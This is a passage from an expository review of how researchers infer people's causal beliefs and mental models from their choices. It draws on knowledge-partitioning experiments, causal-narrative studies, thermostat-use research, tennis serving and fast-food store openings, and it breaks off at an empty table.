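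The problem is larger when a person's wants change but their beliefs don't. Ruth has one theory of the thermostat, but she sets the dial high with probability 0.27 when calm and 0.73 when the need is urgent. A perfect method would find two policies in her record and the same two in Sam's. Kasahara and Shimotsu make a related point in their 2006 paper. Once the types are separated, an observer of each type is in the same position as an observer of a single type, and every world model still fits. If a householder's beliefs and wants both change, there may be four policies. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) explains why finding all four would not reveal what produced them. Two separate hidden variables with two values each can produce the same mixture as one variable with four values.

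Choices from different settings can help separate a mixture if they share a hidden label. Suppose that Ruth and Sam each set a thermostat and a gas fire on the same evenings, half of which are urgent, though the observer can't tell which. Urgency makes Ruth want more heat everywhere, so she sets both devices high on 30% of evenings, compared with 25% if the two choices had the same overall rates but were unrelated. For Sam, urgency changes only his theory of how the thermostat works. He sets the gas fire high with probability 0.73 whether or not the evening is urgent, so his two choices are unrelated. A link between the choices therefore suggests that urgency changes what the householder wants, and the lack of one suggests that it changes what they believe about thermostats. This inference fails if urgency also changes how Sam thinks the gas fire works, because his choices would then be linked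 too.

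## Laboratory experiments on which model people use

Being in a hurry changes what Ruth wants and how Sam thinks the thermostat works, but they may set the dial the same way. A psychologist could ask each of them how long the house would take to warm up with the dial at 20 and with it at 25. Wanting more heat is no reason to change either answer. If Sam gives the same time for both settings when he is calm and different times when he is in a hurry, his beliefs have changed. Psychologists have used questions like these to test whether people answer the same problem differently in different contexts. More recently, economists have paid people for choices that depend on a causal model, and inferred the model from their choices.

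### One fire, two predictions

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked expert firefighters to predict the spread of bush fires. Fires tend to move with the wind and up slopes. When the wind blows downhill, these tendencies conflict, and the fire's direction depends on the wind's strength. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when the wind blew downhill.

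In a second experiment, some problems described a fire as one to be controlled, and others described the same fire as a back-burn, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. The experts expected the fire to spread uphill against the wind when it was described as a back-burn, but downhill with the wind when they had to control it. Novices' predictions did not depend on the description.

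The experts' habit makes sense given their experience. Firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters most, while most fires that need controlling occur in strong winds. Each way of predicting works well in the conditions where the experts learned it. They seem to have two transition beliefs and a gating rule that selects between them by the kind of fire.

They might instead have a single model and treat the word "back-burn" as a hint that the wind is lighter than the problem states. To rule this out, an experimenter has to control how people learn what the labels mean. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang did so in *Simplified learning in complex situations* (2002), where they taught non-firefighters a U-shaped relationship between wind and fire speed. As a downhill wind picks up, it first slows a fire climbing the slope, then drives it downhill faster and faster. Most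 examples from the falling half of the curve were labelled "back-burn", and most from the rising half were labelled "to-be-controlled". The exceptions gave participants evidence that the label made no difference.

The participants then made predictions for the whole range of winds under both labels. Their predictions for strong winds labelled "back-burn" closely resembled those of a control group who had seen only the falling half of the curve, so what they had learned about strong winds under the other label seemed to have no influence. If they had treated the label only as a hint and used everything they knew, their predictions should have differed from the control group's.

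### A colour that should not matter

Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, used colour as an arbitrary cue. Participants sorted rectangles, each with a vertical bar inside it, into categories A and B. The correct category depended on the rectangle's height and the bar's position. When these two measurements are plotted against each other, category A is a diagonal band and category B is everything on either side of it. During training, rectangles near the band's upper edge were one colour, say red, and those near its lower edge were another, say green. Half of the rectangles in each colour belonged to each category, so colour showed only which edge of the band was relevant, not which category was correct.

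A participant could learn the whole band and ignore colour, or learn a simpler rule for each colour: a red rectangle is an A if it lies below the upper edge, and a green one is an A if it lies above the lower edge. Both strategies give perfect answers in training, but they can give different answers for a new rectangle far above the band. Someone who learned the whole band will call it a B whatever its colour, while someone using the two rules will call it a B if it is red and an A if it is green.

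About a third of the participants followed the two-rule strategy completely. A slightly larger group used the whole band, and the researchers could not identify the strategy of the rest. *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003) reported a similar result from four earlier experiments, in which the knowledge many participants had shown in one context did not affect their strategy in another.

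Averages would have hidden this split, because a small average effect could come from a slight influence on everyone or a strong influence on some people. In one later experiment with the same band, colour changed the average probability of answering A by only 0.2 to 0.3 for new rectangles outside the band. The researchers compared each person's answers with the pattern that each strategy would produce. Of the 100 participants in that series, 14 switched rules completely, 17 used a one-edge rule in one colour only, 58 used the whole band throughout, and 11 fitted no pattern.

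Partitioning also depended on how hard the task was. When participants sorted upright rectangles by height and width, they learned quickly and ignored colour. When the researchers tilted the rectangles and reversed the slope of the band, participants learned more slowly at first and colour mattered again. An observer therefore can't assume that someone who uses a single model for an easy problem will also use a single model for a hard one.

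### Rules with a gate

Yang and Lewandowsky also compared two kinds of psychological theory. An *exemplar model* stores every training example and puts a new item in the category of the stored examples it most resembles, giving more weight to features that have proved useful. The exemplar model they tested could not reproduce the partitioning. Colour adds nothing to the two measurements as a predictor of the category, so a model that learns one set of weights for all its features is likely to give colour little weight.

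A *mixture-of-experts* model did better. The "experts" are simple rules, and a separate gate learns how much weight to give each rule in each context. If $x$ is the rectangle and $c$ its colour, the probability of answering A is

$$P(A \mid x, c) = \sum_k g(k \mid c)\, P_k(A \mid x).$$

This is the same weighted average as in the householder's likelihood, with rules for sorting rectangles in place of world models. As an invented example, suppose that for a rectangle far above the band, the lower-edge rule gives an A with probability 0.9 and the upper-edge rule with probability 0.1. If the gate selects the lower-edge rule 95% of the time for green rectangles and 5% of the time for red ones, the person will answer A with probability 0.86 when the rectangle is green and 0.14 when it is red, even though neither rule uses colour.

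*Population of Linear Experts* (2004) applies the same idea to learning a function. Each expert is a straight line, so a falling line and a rising line can together cover the U-shaped curve for fires. The theory assumes that people partition their knowledge whenever they face a complex task, but data on individuals suggest that this is too strong. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had people forecast the position of a target that moved in a sine wave. When a context cue varied systematically with the target's movement, only some participants came to rely on it. Participants who saw a randomly varying cue did not rely on it.

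A person's past experience with a cue therefore helps an observer predict the gating rule. An observer who knew that a firefighter had met back-burns only in light winds could guess which model the word "back-burn" would bring to mind. The observer might be able to make a similar guess about a householder who had learned about thermostats from a heating bill, and about heat from the taps and the gas fire.

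### When nobody announces the context

People often have to work out the context from what happens to them, unlike the firefighters, who knew which kind of fire they were dealing with. Collins and Koechlin, in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* (2012), studied this with *task sets*, rules for responding to a set of stimuli. Participants saw digits and learned by trial and error which key to press for each one. The correct pairings changed from time to time without warning, and the feedback was occasionally wrong, so being told once that a response was incorrect didn't necessarily mean the pairings had changed. In some sessions old pairings came back, while in others every change brought new ones.

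In the computational model that best predicted people's choices, a person tracks how reliable a few task sets currently seem. If one of them is more likely to be reliable than not, that task set guides the next response. Otherwise the person tries a new task set, built partly from old ones in memory. Collins and Koechlin estimated that people can monitor only three or four task sets at once.

People returning to an old task set should behave differently from people learning a new one. Someone who recognises an old set after getting one digit right can immediately respond correctly to the other digits, whereas someone learning a new set has to discover the correct response to each digit separately. Similarly, if a householder who resumed one habit based on the valve theory immediately resumed the others, that would suggest a return to the whole theory and not just to one habit.

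Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert found a similar process in movement, in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (2021). Participants reached for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand to one side, and they learned to push back. After they had practised for a long time, the robot briefly pushed the other way, until they had apparently unlearned the first response. The robot then held their hand on a straight path, so that they could no longer see errors. They gradually began to push against the first force again, without being retrained. When the robot briefly applied the first force twice at this stage, much of the old response returned and lasted.

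In the researchers' theory, people keep a separate memory for each context and continually estimate how likely each context is. Their movements blend the memories according to these probabilities. Behaviour can therefore change through what the researchers call *proper learning*, in which a memory changes, or *apparent learning*, in which only the estimate of the context changes.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), describes an experiment in which Acuña and Schrater (2010) had participants choose repeatedly between options whose rewards might be independent or linked. Exploring each option is useful if the rewards are independent, but if they are linked, trying one option gives information about the other. When the evidence was ambiguous, people explored an intermediate amount, which changed smoothly with the evidence.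 They seemed to give weight to both possibilities at once.

Gershman (2017) tested what people expected in contexts they had never seen. Participants who had learned that the context was irrelevant expected a cue to mean the same thing in a new context. Participants for whom the context had changed the cue's meaning during training were reluctant to apply what they had learned to a new one. This kind of test can help with a difficulty in the earlier experiments. A person who sorts rectangles by colour might have two rules and a gate, or one complicated rule that mentions colour, and both accounts predict the same responses to every red or green rectangle. Responses to a blue rectangle might distinguish the accounts, but only if the researcher also specifies what the gate does with an unfamiliar colour.

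### Causal stories about the same data

Economists have adapted the approach to causal models. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, showed participants a table of past choices, outcomes and a third variable, represented by a symbol. One of their datasets had the following 16 rows.

| Choice | Symbol | Outcome | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Triangle | Good | 4 |
| Blue | Hash | Bad | 4 |
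| Green | Hash | Good | 4 |
| Green | Hash | Bad | 4 |

Blue and green each lead to a good outcome half of the time, so the choice makes no difference. But the triangle appears only with blue, and the outcome is always good when it appears. A *Chain* narrative pointed this out and advised choosing blue more often. It suggests that the choice affects the symbol, which in turn affects the outcome. A person who believes this will combine two correct frequencies into a wrong prediction. Blue brings a triangle half of the time, the outcome is good every time with a triangle and a third of the time with a hash, and so

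$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{blue}) = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac23, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid \text{green}) = \tfrac13.$$

A *Collider* narrative described the same table differently. According to it, blue always fails when the symbol is a hash, and people should choose green more often to counteract this. This suggests that the choice and the symbol affect the outcome separately. If so, a triangle turns up a quarter of the time whatever the person chooses, so blue succeeds only a quarter of the time. The table contains no case of green with a triangle, so someone who believes the narrative has to guess how well that would work, but green looks better whatever they guess.

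Participants chose the share $d$ of future choices that would be blue. They earned a dollar for a good outcome, less a penalty of $\tfrac23(d - \tfrac12)^2$ for moving away from an even split. The best share, given a person's beliefs, is

$$d = \tfrac12 + \tfrac34\big[P(\text{good} \mid \text{blue}) - P(\text{good} \mid \text{green})\big].$$

Someone who understands the table should choose 0.5. Someone who believes the Chain narrative should choose 0.75, and someone who believes the Collider narrative should choose between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on what they guess about the missing case. The researcher can also use the formula in reverse to find the difference in beliefs behind any choice of $d$.

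Among 1,527 online participants, the average choice after the Chain narrative was 0.18 higher than after the Collider narrative. Both narratives moved choices in the predicted direction, but by less than the formula implies. Charles and Kendall attribute this partly to uncertainty, since participants who felt surer of their choices moved further from an even split. In London, 103 university students, who earned about \$17 on average, responded much like the online participants.

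People also had their own models. Before reading any narrative, half of the online participants leaned towards blue, and only a quarter stayed close to an even split. Charles and Kendall asked a separate group of 201 people to write advice for others. For this dataset, 37% gave correct advice, 14.5% gave a version of the Chain story and 2% gave a version of the Collider story. Almost nobody gave the Chain story when the symbol was unrelated to everything else. An observer therefore can't tell which model someone is using just from the explanation they heard, because they may already have formed their own.

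### Did the story do the work?

To test whether participants were just following advice, Charles and Kendall gave them the Chain narrative with a dataset that lacked the pattern the narrative described. They counted anyone who moved towards blue at all as inattentive, which excluded 47% of the online participants and 27% of the students. The results for the remaining participants were similar to those for the full samples.

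A stronger objection, from Ambuehl and colleagues, is that every narrative ended with an instruction to choose one colour more often, and that the instruction alone had similar effects. Charles and Kendall reply that the instruction to choose blue had a larger effect, by 0.05, when the data contained the misleading correlations. They think it reminded people of the Chain story they had already half formed. That fits the advice people wrote, but it also means that a narrative's effect can't directly measure how many people adopted its causal model.

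### Believing two models at once

Charles and Kendall also showed participants both narratives together, and the average choice fell between the averages for each narrative alone. This could happen if some people adopted the Chain narrative and others the Collider narrative, or if each person gave some weight to both. To find out, the researchers paid about 500 participants to report how likely each narrative's causal model was to be true. Participants put all the weight on one of the two competing models in only 8% of cases. Those who gave more weight to the Chain model also tended to choose more blue.

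Such a person is hard to recognise from a single choice. For example, someone might give both narratives equal weight and guess that green with a triangle would succeed half of the time. Blue is better by 0.33 under the Chain model and worse by 0.25 under the Collider model. The average difference is 0.04, so this person would choose a share of 0.53. An observer would probably conclude that the person had understood the data, although they believe two false models.

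This is different from switching. A switcher picks a model and then acts on it, so their choice probabilities are an average of the probabilities under each model. Someone who weighs the models averages the *values* of the options first, and then chooses:

$$\text{switching: } \sum_k w_k\, \pi_k(a \mid s), \qquad\qquad \text{weighing: } \frac{\exp\{\sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

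Repeated choices would distinguish a person who switches between models from one who weighs them. In the example, the switcher would choose a share near 0.75 on some occasions and near 0.31 on others, while the weigher would keep choosing about 0.53. Charles and Kendall's participants made only one choice per dataset with both narratives in view, so the evidence for weighing comes mainly from what they reported. About 40% of the pairs of probabilities they reported were inconsistent, adding up to more than one, but excluding these pairs gave similar results.

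People may be less likely to weigh multiple models when doing so takes more work. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), who told participants that one of two models determined an outcome. When participants first had to calculate the outcome under each model, they used only the more likely model, though they still acknowledged that the other might be right. When the experimenters supplied the outcomes, participants did not rely on only one model. A person can therefore weigh two models on an easy problem but use only one on a hard problem, without changing their beliefs about which model is right.

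In another of Charles and Kendall's experiments, 200 people considered ten real topics, such as gun rights and taxation, and reported how often a Chain and a Collider story applied to each. In 94% of cases they gave both stories some weight. Participants may have been unsure which story was right, but Charles and Kendall acknowledge that they may also have thought each story holds in different times and places.

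### Choosing one model or the other

In Ambuehl and Thysen's (2025) *Choice with Competing Models*, 414 participants at a laboratory in Zurich had to invest money without knowing how the investment would affect their return. Two advisers recommended different amounts, each based on a causal model that linked the investment, the return and two coloured counters. Participants could not compromise between the advisers. One adviser might hold that the investment affects the red counter, which affects the blue one, which affects the return, while the other would reverse the two counters. Because the models differed only in the positions of the counters, participants could not choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

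Participants could open any of 18 charts of correlations in the true data. For example, if the investment affects the return only through the red counter, the two should be unrelated among cases with the same value of that counter. A participant who opens the right chart and finds a relationship can reject that model. Ambuehl and Thysen did not explain this reasoning to the participants.

Ambuehl and Thysen designed 14 rounds so that each strategy would produce a different pattern of choices. Someone who understands correlations between two variables, but not correlations that hold a third variable fixed, can identify the right adviser in eight of the rounds and has to guess in the other six. They estimated how common each strategy was by finding the mix of strategies that best accounted for everyone's choices.

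About three fifths of participants made purely fact-based choices, meaning they could reject every kind of wrong model by checking it against the data. Another 24% detected only some kinds of error, and 17.5% did not use the data consistently. Even the most successful group chose at random in about one round in five, and so picked the wrong adviser in about one round in ten. Tripling the stakes didn't improve choices, which suggests that mistakes came from limited ability rather than lack of effort. The typical participant opened only four of the charts, so most seem to have known what to look for.

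These results look more encouraging than Charles and Kendall's. Ambuehl and Thysen note that the worst possible choices in the main version of the narrative experiment cost a participant only 33 cents. But low stakes are probably not the whole explanation, because higher stakes made no difference in Zurich and the better-paid students in London were also misled. The tasks also differ, and testing a definite claim against a chart of the relevant correlation is probably easier than noticing, from a table of rows, that an appealing story has the causes in the wrong order.

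A choice of adviser does not always show which model a person believes. About 18% of participants chose cautiously when they could not tell which model was right, limiting their losses in case the advice was wrong. Only 4% chose the adviser who promised the most. A householder who can't decide between the valve and feedback theories might likewise set the thermostat to 20 because that is tolerable under both, and an observer would mistake this caution for belief in the feedback theory.

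Participants' choices also depended on how the experimenters presented the payoffs. When the experimenters withheld the causal models and the data, about a third of participants appeared to choose the adviser who promised the best outcome. This fell to about a tenth when the screen showed directly what a participant would earn from each option if either adviser were right. Most of the apparent optimism therefore arose because participants had not worked out the consequences of their choices. An observer who assumed that they had understood their options would have misjudged their attitude to risk.

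### Models that nobody suggested

Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, showed 230 students in San Diego records of 11 imaginary machines, each with a red light, a blue light and a sound. The students had no models to choose from. They studied 27 trials from each machine and took notes. Later, with only their notes to help them, they predicted from the lights whether each machine would make its sound. One randomly selected prediction earned \$25 if it was correct.

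On average, 71% of predictions were accurate, compared with 50% for guessing at random and 81% for the best possible rule. Two students with the same information made opposite predictions 28% of the time. Nearly all the variation in performance came from differences between students rather than machines. Students also often repeated their mistakes. Of those who overlooked a useful light in a machine with little noise, 67% did so again in a noisier version. Of those who relied on a useless light, 54% did so again.

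Overlooking a light may sometimes be a sensible simplification, and experiments on planning suggest that people leave out details to make a task manageable. Even students with a wrong rule did better on the combinations of lights where mistakes mattered most. But many students who overlooked useful lights also failed to use the simple fact that the sound was on more often than off, which is hard to explain as efficient simplification.

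A new question can reveal learning that people's earlier predictions didn't show. In some machines, only the red light was connected with the sound. In others, the blue light tended to go with the red light, which in turn went with the sound. When both lights are visible, the best rule for both kinds of machine is to predict the sound when the red light is on. Fréchette and colleagues looked at students who followed this rule for both kinds, and then hid the red light from them. When the blue light came on, these students became 79 percentage points more likely to predict the sound in the machines where the lights were linked, but only 15 points more likely in the others, showing that they had learned about the link.

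People's consistent mistakes do not establish that each person has a fixed type, because each machine was a separate problem with its own data, and no student faced the same machine in two contexts. The analysis also assigned one rule to all 27 predictions a student made about a machine. About a fifth of these sets fitted no definite rule, and Fréchette and colleagues classified them as random guessing at a fixed rate. A student who kept switching between two rules could have ended up in that group.

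### Known payoffs and a list of candidates

All the experiments that pay for choices rely on knowing what the participants want. Suppose that someone in the narrative experiment simply likes blue, and would pay $b$ dollars for it. Their best share becomes

$$d = \tfrac12 + \tfrac34\big[P(\text{good} \mid \text{blue}) - P(\text{good} \mid \text{green}) + b\big],$$

so a choice of 0.75 could mean full belief in the Chain narrative, or a liking for blue worth 33 cents. The experimenters can check for this because they control the data as well as the payments. Before they read any narrative, participants chose blue 57% of the time on average with the misleading correlations and 53% of the time without them. A liking for blue should have affected both figures equally, so it can't explain the difference. Nobody can pay a householder to stop caring about warmth, or remove one correlation from their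 memories of past winters.

The researchers also had a short list of possible models or rules. Charles and Kendall gave the candidates to participants, as did Ambuehl and Thysen. Fréchette and colleagues did not, but they still used a list in their analysis. Two lights have four combinations, and a rule predicts either sound or silence for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Fréchette and colleagues added random guessing as a seventeenth candidate. With five lights there would be 32 combinations and more than four billion rules. An observer of everyday decisions usually has no such list, and may not even know which features of the situation the models should include.

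Asking people for their models instead has not worked well so far. Ambuehl and colleagues report that in Ambuehl and Huang (2025), participants interacted with three variables for 100 rounds, then drew the causal relationships and estimated the effect of each possible intervention. The estimates predicted people's choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates. Written explanations are also hard to interpret. When two research assistants turned people's accounts of inflation into causal graphs, their graphs matched exactly only 51% of the time. When one of them found an indirect effect in an account, the other drew the same graph 21% of the time.

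Ambuehl and Huang also tested whether a list of causal graphs could describe people's beliefs. They compared each participant's estimates with every possible weighted average of graphs fitted to the data. The estimates were about three times closer to the best average than random answers would have been, but they still broke restrictions that any such average must satisfy. Many participants also saw effects only a quarter as large as those in the data. This is a problem for methods that assume people fit their causal model to the data without error, such as Ellis and Thysen's theorem. An observer who considers only causal graphs can always find a best-fitting mixture, but it may still describe the person's beliefs poorly.

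## Evidence from everyday and professional decisions

Laboratory experimenters control what people know about a problem and pay them for good answers, but researchers who study everyday decisions have to work with whatever records of behaviour they can get. Kempton's study of thermostats drew on a record of what households did and interviews about what people believed, but the two came from different people.

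### Two houses in New Jersey

Researchers at Princeton University recorded hourly thermostat settings for two years in the identical townhouses of 26 upper-middle-class New Jersey families. Kempton picked out two families with contrasting habits. In the first house, the setting usually changed when the family's routine did, at about eight in the morning, at noon, and between five and eight in the evening. Sometimes it stayed the same for days. In the second, someone seems to have adjusted the thermostat at least once an hour whenever anybody was awake, and the settings ranged from 16 to 29°C.

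Kempton took the first pattern as a sign of the feedback theory and the second as a sign of the valve theory, since someone who balances the heat by hand could need many adjustments. But nobody interviewed the families in the 26 houses, so there was no independent evidence of what they believed. Kempton acknowledged in a footnote that frequent changes could come from a disagreement about how warm the house should be. Two people who both hold the feedback theory but want 18 and 23 degrees could keep changing the setting all day, and an hourly log doesn't show who changed it.

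### Bill

Kempton gathered the evidence about beliefs in Michigan, interviewing 30 households about energy use in general and then 12 people in more depth about comfort and thermostats. The clearest user of the valve model was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties. He compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator and thought it worked like a tap or an electric mixer, not a light switch.

Bill said that in a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of heat quickly, then turn it down. But he also had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful, and that he ought to choose the final setting and put up with the cold until the house warmed up. When he followed his conscience, he used the dial as a feedback user would. Bill is a real example of a want hiding a belief, like the invented Ruth, whose guilt about wasting fuel kept her dial low on calm evenings.

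His beliefs also changed during the interview. He remembered that his parents' furnace used to turn itself on and off at night, which the valve theory couldn't explain. He suggested that some more sophisticated thermostats might measure the room's temperature and regulate themselves, but he treated his parents' thermostat as a special case. Seven months later, he told Kempton that the questions had forced this idea on him and that he had since forgotten it. Asking someone how a device works can therefore prompt them to build a model they don't otherwise use.

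Kempton saw Bill's return to the valve theory as a sign that such theories resist change. Three people who used the feedback theory also told Kempton that their spouses turned the thermostat up to heat the house faster, and that repeated attempts to talk them out of it had failed.

### How common is the valve theory?

Kempton had no national survey behind the estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. It came from three small groups:

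| People asked | Evidence of the valve theory |
|---|---|
| 12 people in Michigan | 2 gave the full theory and at least 3 more gave part of it |
| Residents of 38 new houses in rural Wales | 62% said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full |
| 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 24% to 46% would set the dial above the temperature they wanted, to heat a cold house quickly |

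None of these was a representative sample of Americans, and the Welsh figure lies outside the estimated range. The student question may also have counted some people who didn't hold the valve theory, because someone who holds the feedback theory can also overshoot for comfort.

The students' answers varied with the questions they had just answered about similar situations. A question about a tap may bring the valve theory to mind, but the sample is too small to be sure. If the 43 students formed two nearly equal groups, chance would produce a gap of at least 22 percentage points about one time in eight.

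### Recording and interviewing the same households

A second study by Kempton, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, combined instrument readings with interviews of the residents in the same seven Michigan houses. The instruments recorded the thermostat setting every fifteen minutes, along with other data such as the furnace's running time and the opening of windows.

One couple in their early sixties regularly kept their house at about 17°C at night and when they were out, and at 21 or 22°C when they were at home. The husband's explanation, which matched the record, was that the thermostat runs the furnace to maintain the temperature and that a cooler house loses less heat.

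Jonelle, a nutritionist, lived with her elderly mother, three grandchildren and occasional visitors. Their thermostat settings ranged from 10 to 30°C with no clear daily cycle. In her first interview, Jonelle seemed to describe a regular routine, and she explained that the furnace comes back on when the house has cooled. Kempton initially expected the record to show regular settings. In a second interview, after the researchers showed her graphs of her household's behaviour, Jonelle explained that she set the dial to 85°F (29°C) to get the house hot, not to reach 85°F, and would turn the dial down afterwards. She also spoke of a "high heat" that came out at higher settings.

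Jonelle's beliefs fit neither of the two theories. In the notation used earlier for the furnace's heat $H$, the dial setting $D$ and the thermometer reading $T$, they look more like a hybrid:

$$H = \begin{cases} cD & \text{if } T < D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In this model, the furnace switches on and off automatically, but it also runs hotter when the dial is higher. An observer who considers only the valve and feedback theories might conclude that Jonelle switches between them, when she could have been using one hybrid model all along. Placing a warm lamp beside the thermostat would help distinguish these possibilities. On a cold evening, someone with the hybrid model and someone using the valve theory at the time would both turn the dial too high, but only the person with the hybrid model would object to the lamp.

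The interviews also revealed a mistaken belief that had no effect on behaviour. A house loses heat through its outer surface, but everyone who gave a clear answer thought that closing off a room in the middle of the house would save heat, as if heat loss depended on the volume of heated space. All the rooms that people actually closed off had outside walls, so no record of their behaviour could have revealed the mistake.

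Kempton chose these cases as illustrations and says that two examples can't prove that the models caused the behaviour. Several people also adjusted Jonelle's thermostat, so her explanation may not account for all the changes in the record.

### Radiator valves in a care home

Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial*, looked for Kempton's theories in a larger set of homes. They analysed 12 months of settings from smart radiator valves in 47 flats for older people in Portsmouth. Despite the name, these devices follow the feedback theory, since each one shuts off the hot water when the room reaches the chosen temperature. The researchers divided the flats into three groups by how often the settings changed:

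| Group | Share of flats | Median changes in the living room | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.5% | 2 | Hardly ever touched the control |
| Medium | 49% | 13 | Made small changes, more often in cold weather |
| High | 26.5% | 167 | Moved daily between the lowest and highest settings |

Aragon and colleagues conclude that only the medium group, about half of the residents, used the controls in a way that fits how the controls work. However, they divided the groups at the upper and lower quantiles of the number of changes, so the groups would have contained about a quarter, a half and a quarter of the residents whatever the residents believed.

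It's also doubtful that the medium group held the feedback theory. Aragon and colleagues cite these residents' more frequent radiator adjustments in cold weather as evidence that they did, but Kempton expects this behaviour from people who hold the valve theory, not the feedback theory. In the flat that Aragon and colleagues use to illustrate feedback behaviour, the room never reached the chosen temperature, apparently because the radiator wasn't powerful enough. Leaving the dial alone in that flat is consistent with almost any theory of what the dial does.

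Residents in the high group may have kept using the new radiator valves like the building's old ones, which could only be fully open or fully closed. The researchers prefer this explanation, which involves neither theory. Residents in the low group may have been comfortable, or unable to reach the controls. The researchers talked informally with residents about how easy the valves were to use, but didn't interview them about how they thought the valves worked. They also lost all the data from July to October, and so many other readings that they couldn't follow how residents adapted to the new system.

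### A feedback user in a comfort battle

In *Mental Models*, Revell (2015) interviewed six householders in Southampton, mostly overseas postgraduates with families, who lived in similar houses with the same heating controls. They came from warm countries and had little experience of central heating. During each interview, Revell and the householder built a diagram of how the householder thought the system worked, which the householder then checked.

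One woman, Participant A, clearly held the feedback theory. She described a routine of 23 degrees in the evening, 21 overnight and 20 during the day. But she and her husband had what Revell calls a "comfort battle". He often turned the dial up to 22 while he studied downstairs, and she turned it back to 20 when she exercised upstairs. A recorder on their thermostat would have shown the frequent changes that Kempton associated with the valve theory, for the reason given in Kempton's footnote.

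A mistaken belief about another part of the system made the battle worse. Participant A thought the hall thermostat measured the temperature of the whole house and didn't know each radiator had its own control. If she had known, she could have kept the upstairs cool without affecting her husband. An observer who looks only for beliefs about the thermostat would miss this explanation.

Revell also looked for two newer theories. Under the *timer theory*, a higher setting makes the boiler run for longer, and under the *switch theory*, the thermostat only turns the heating on and off. These theories fitted what some householders believed about other controls. Some of their accounts of the thermostat fitted the feedback theory, but others were too ambiguous to classify. One participant behaved like a feedback user without holding the feedback theory. The study relied on self-reported behaviour,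 so Revell could compare people's beliefs with what they said they did, but not with a record of their settings.

### Serving to win

A professional tennis server wants to win the game, so an observer can take the reward as known and infer the server's beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used records of whether professionals served to the receiver's left, right or body.

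A server who always chose the same direction would be predictable, so servers need to vary direction. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the server mixes several directions in equilibrium, they must all be equally good, because otherwise the server would use the better ones more. Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that every serve strategy gave the same probability of winning the service game. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game, to find the best response to the receiver. This strategy would have significantly increased the chance of winning for most of the elite servers.

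To see how an observer could estimate a server's beliefs, suppose that the server chooses only between left and right, and believes that these win the point with probabilities $q_L$ and $q_R$. Let $V^+$ and $V^-$ be the server's chances of winning the game after winning or losing the point. The softmax rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})} = \frac{(q_L - q_R)(V^+ - V^-)}{\sigma}.$$

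In an invented example, the server expects to win about 65% of points. At deuce, their chance of winning the game is 0.92 if they win the next point and 0.50 if they lose it. If they serve left 60% of the time and $\sigma$ is 0.05, they must believe that serving left raises their chance of winning the point by about 5 percentage points. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, they must believe it raises that chance by about 10 percentage points.

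The score provides another check. At 40–0, the next point changes the chance of winning the game by less than 0.03. With $\sigma$ at 0.05, a server with the same beliefs should go left only 51% of the time. If they still go left 60% of the time, one set of beliefs and one level of noise can't explain both figures. The server may have different beliefs under pressure or choose more carefully when the point matters.

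The finding that professionals could have served better doesn't by itself show that their beliefs were wrong. A server might know which direction works best but be poor at varying serves unpredictably, or might save energy for later games. In the second case, the reward is winning the match, and an observer who assumed the server cared only about the current game would mistake saving energy for a false belief.

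*Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) describes a similar study by Hortaçsu and Puller of electricity suppliers in Texas. The researchers knew the firms' costs as well as their bids, so they could calculate how each firm should have bid. Large firms responded well to their competitors, but small firms offered little power even when supplying more would have been profitable. After interviewing traders, Hortaçsu and Puller attributed the small firms' behaviour to a lack of strategic ability in their bidding departments. They could not have distinguished that explanation from false beliefs about competitors using the bids alone.

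### Burger King's beliefs about McDonald's

Economists don't usually have such good data on profits. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) estimated beliefs without it, using where McDonald's and Burger King chose to open stores in the early years of the UK fast-food industry.

According to Aguirregabiria, McDonald's considered how many stores Burger King already had in a market when deciding whether to open another of its own. Burger King was much less likely to open a store in a market where it already had some, but the number of McDonald's stores there made almost no difference. Standard models can't explain this, because they assume that both firms predict each other correctly and compete for the same customers. An economist who assumed that both firms' beliefs were correct might conclude that McDonald's did Burger King no harm.

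Aguirregabiria and Magesan separate beliefs from profits with an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some variable affects a firm's beliefs but not its profits directly. Their variable is the rival's network of stores in the previous year, which helps a firm predict where the rival will operate this year but has no further effect on the firm's profit.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $b(d)$ be Burger King's belief about how likely McDonald's is to open in a district at distance $d$ from its existing stores. If a new store is worth $m$ without a rival and $m - c$ with one, and $\sigma = 1$, then Burger King's log-odds of opening are

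$$\ell(d) = m - c\,b(d).$$

Comparing three distances removes both $m$ and $c$:

$$\frac{\ell(d_3)-\ell(d_1)}{\ell(d_2)-\ell(d_1)} = \frac{b(d_3)-b(d_1)}{b(d_2)-b(d_1)}.$$

The left-hand side comes from Burger King's choices. If its beliefs are correct, the right-hand side should match how often McDonald's actually opens stores, so an observer can test for biased beliefs without knowing either firm's profits.

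| District | McDonald's opens | Burger King's log-odds of opening |
|---|---|---|
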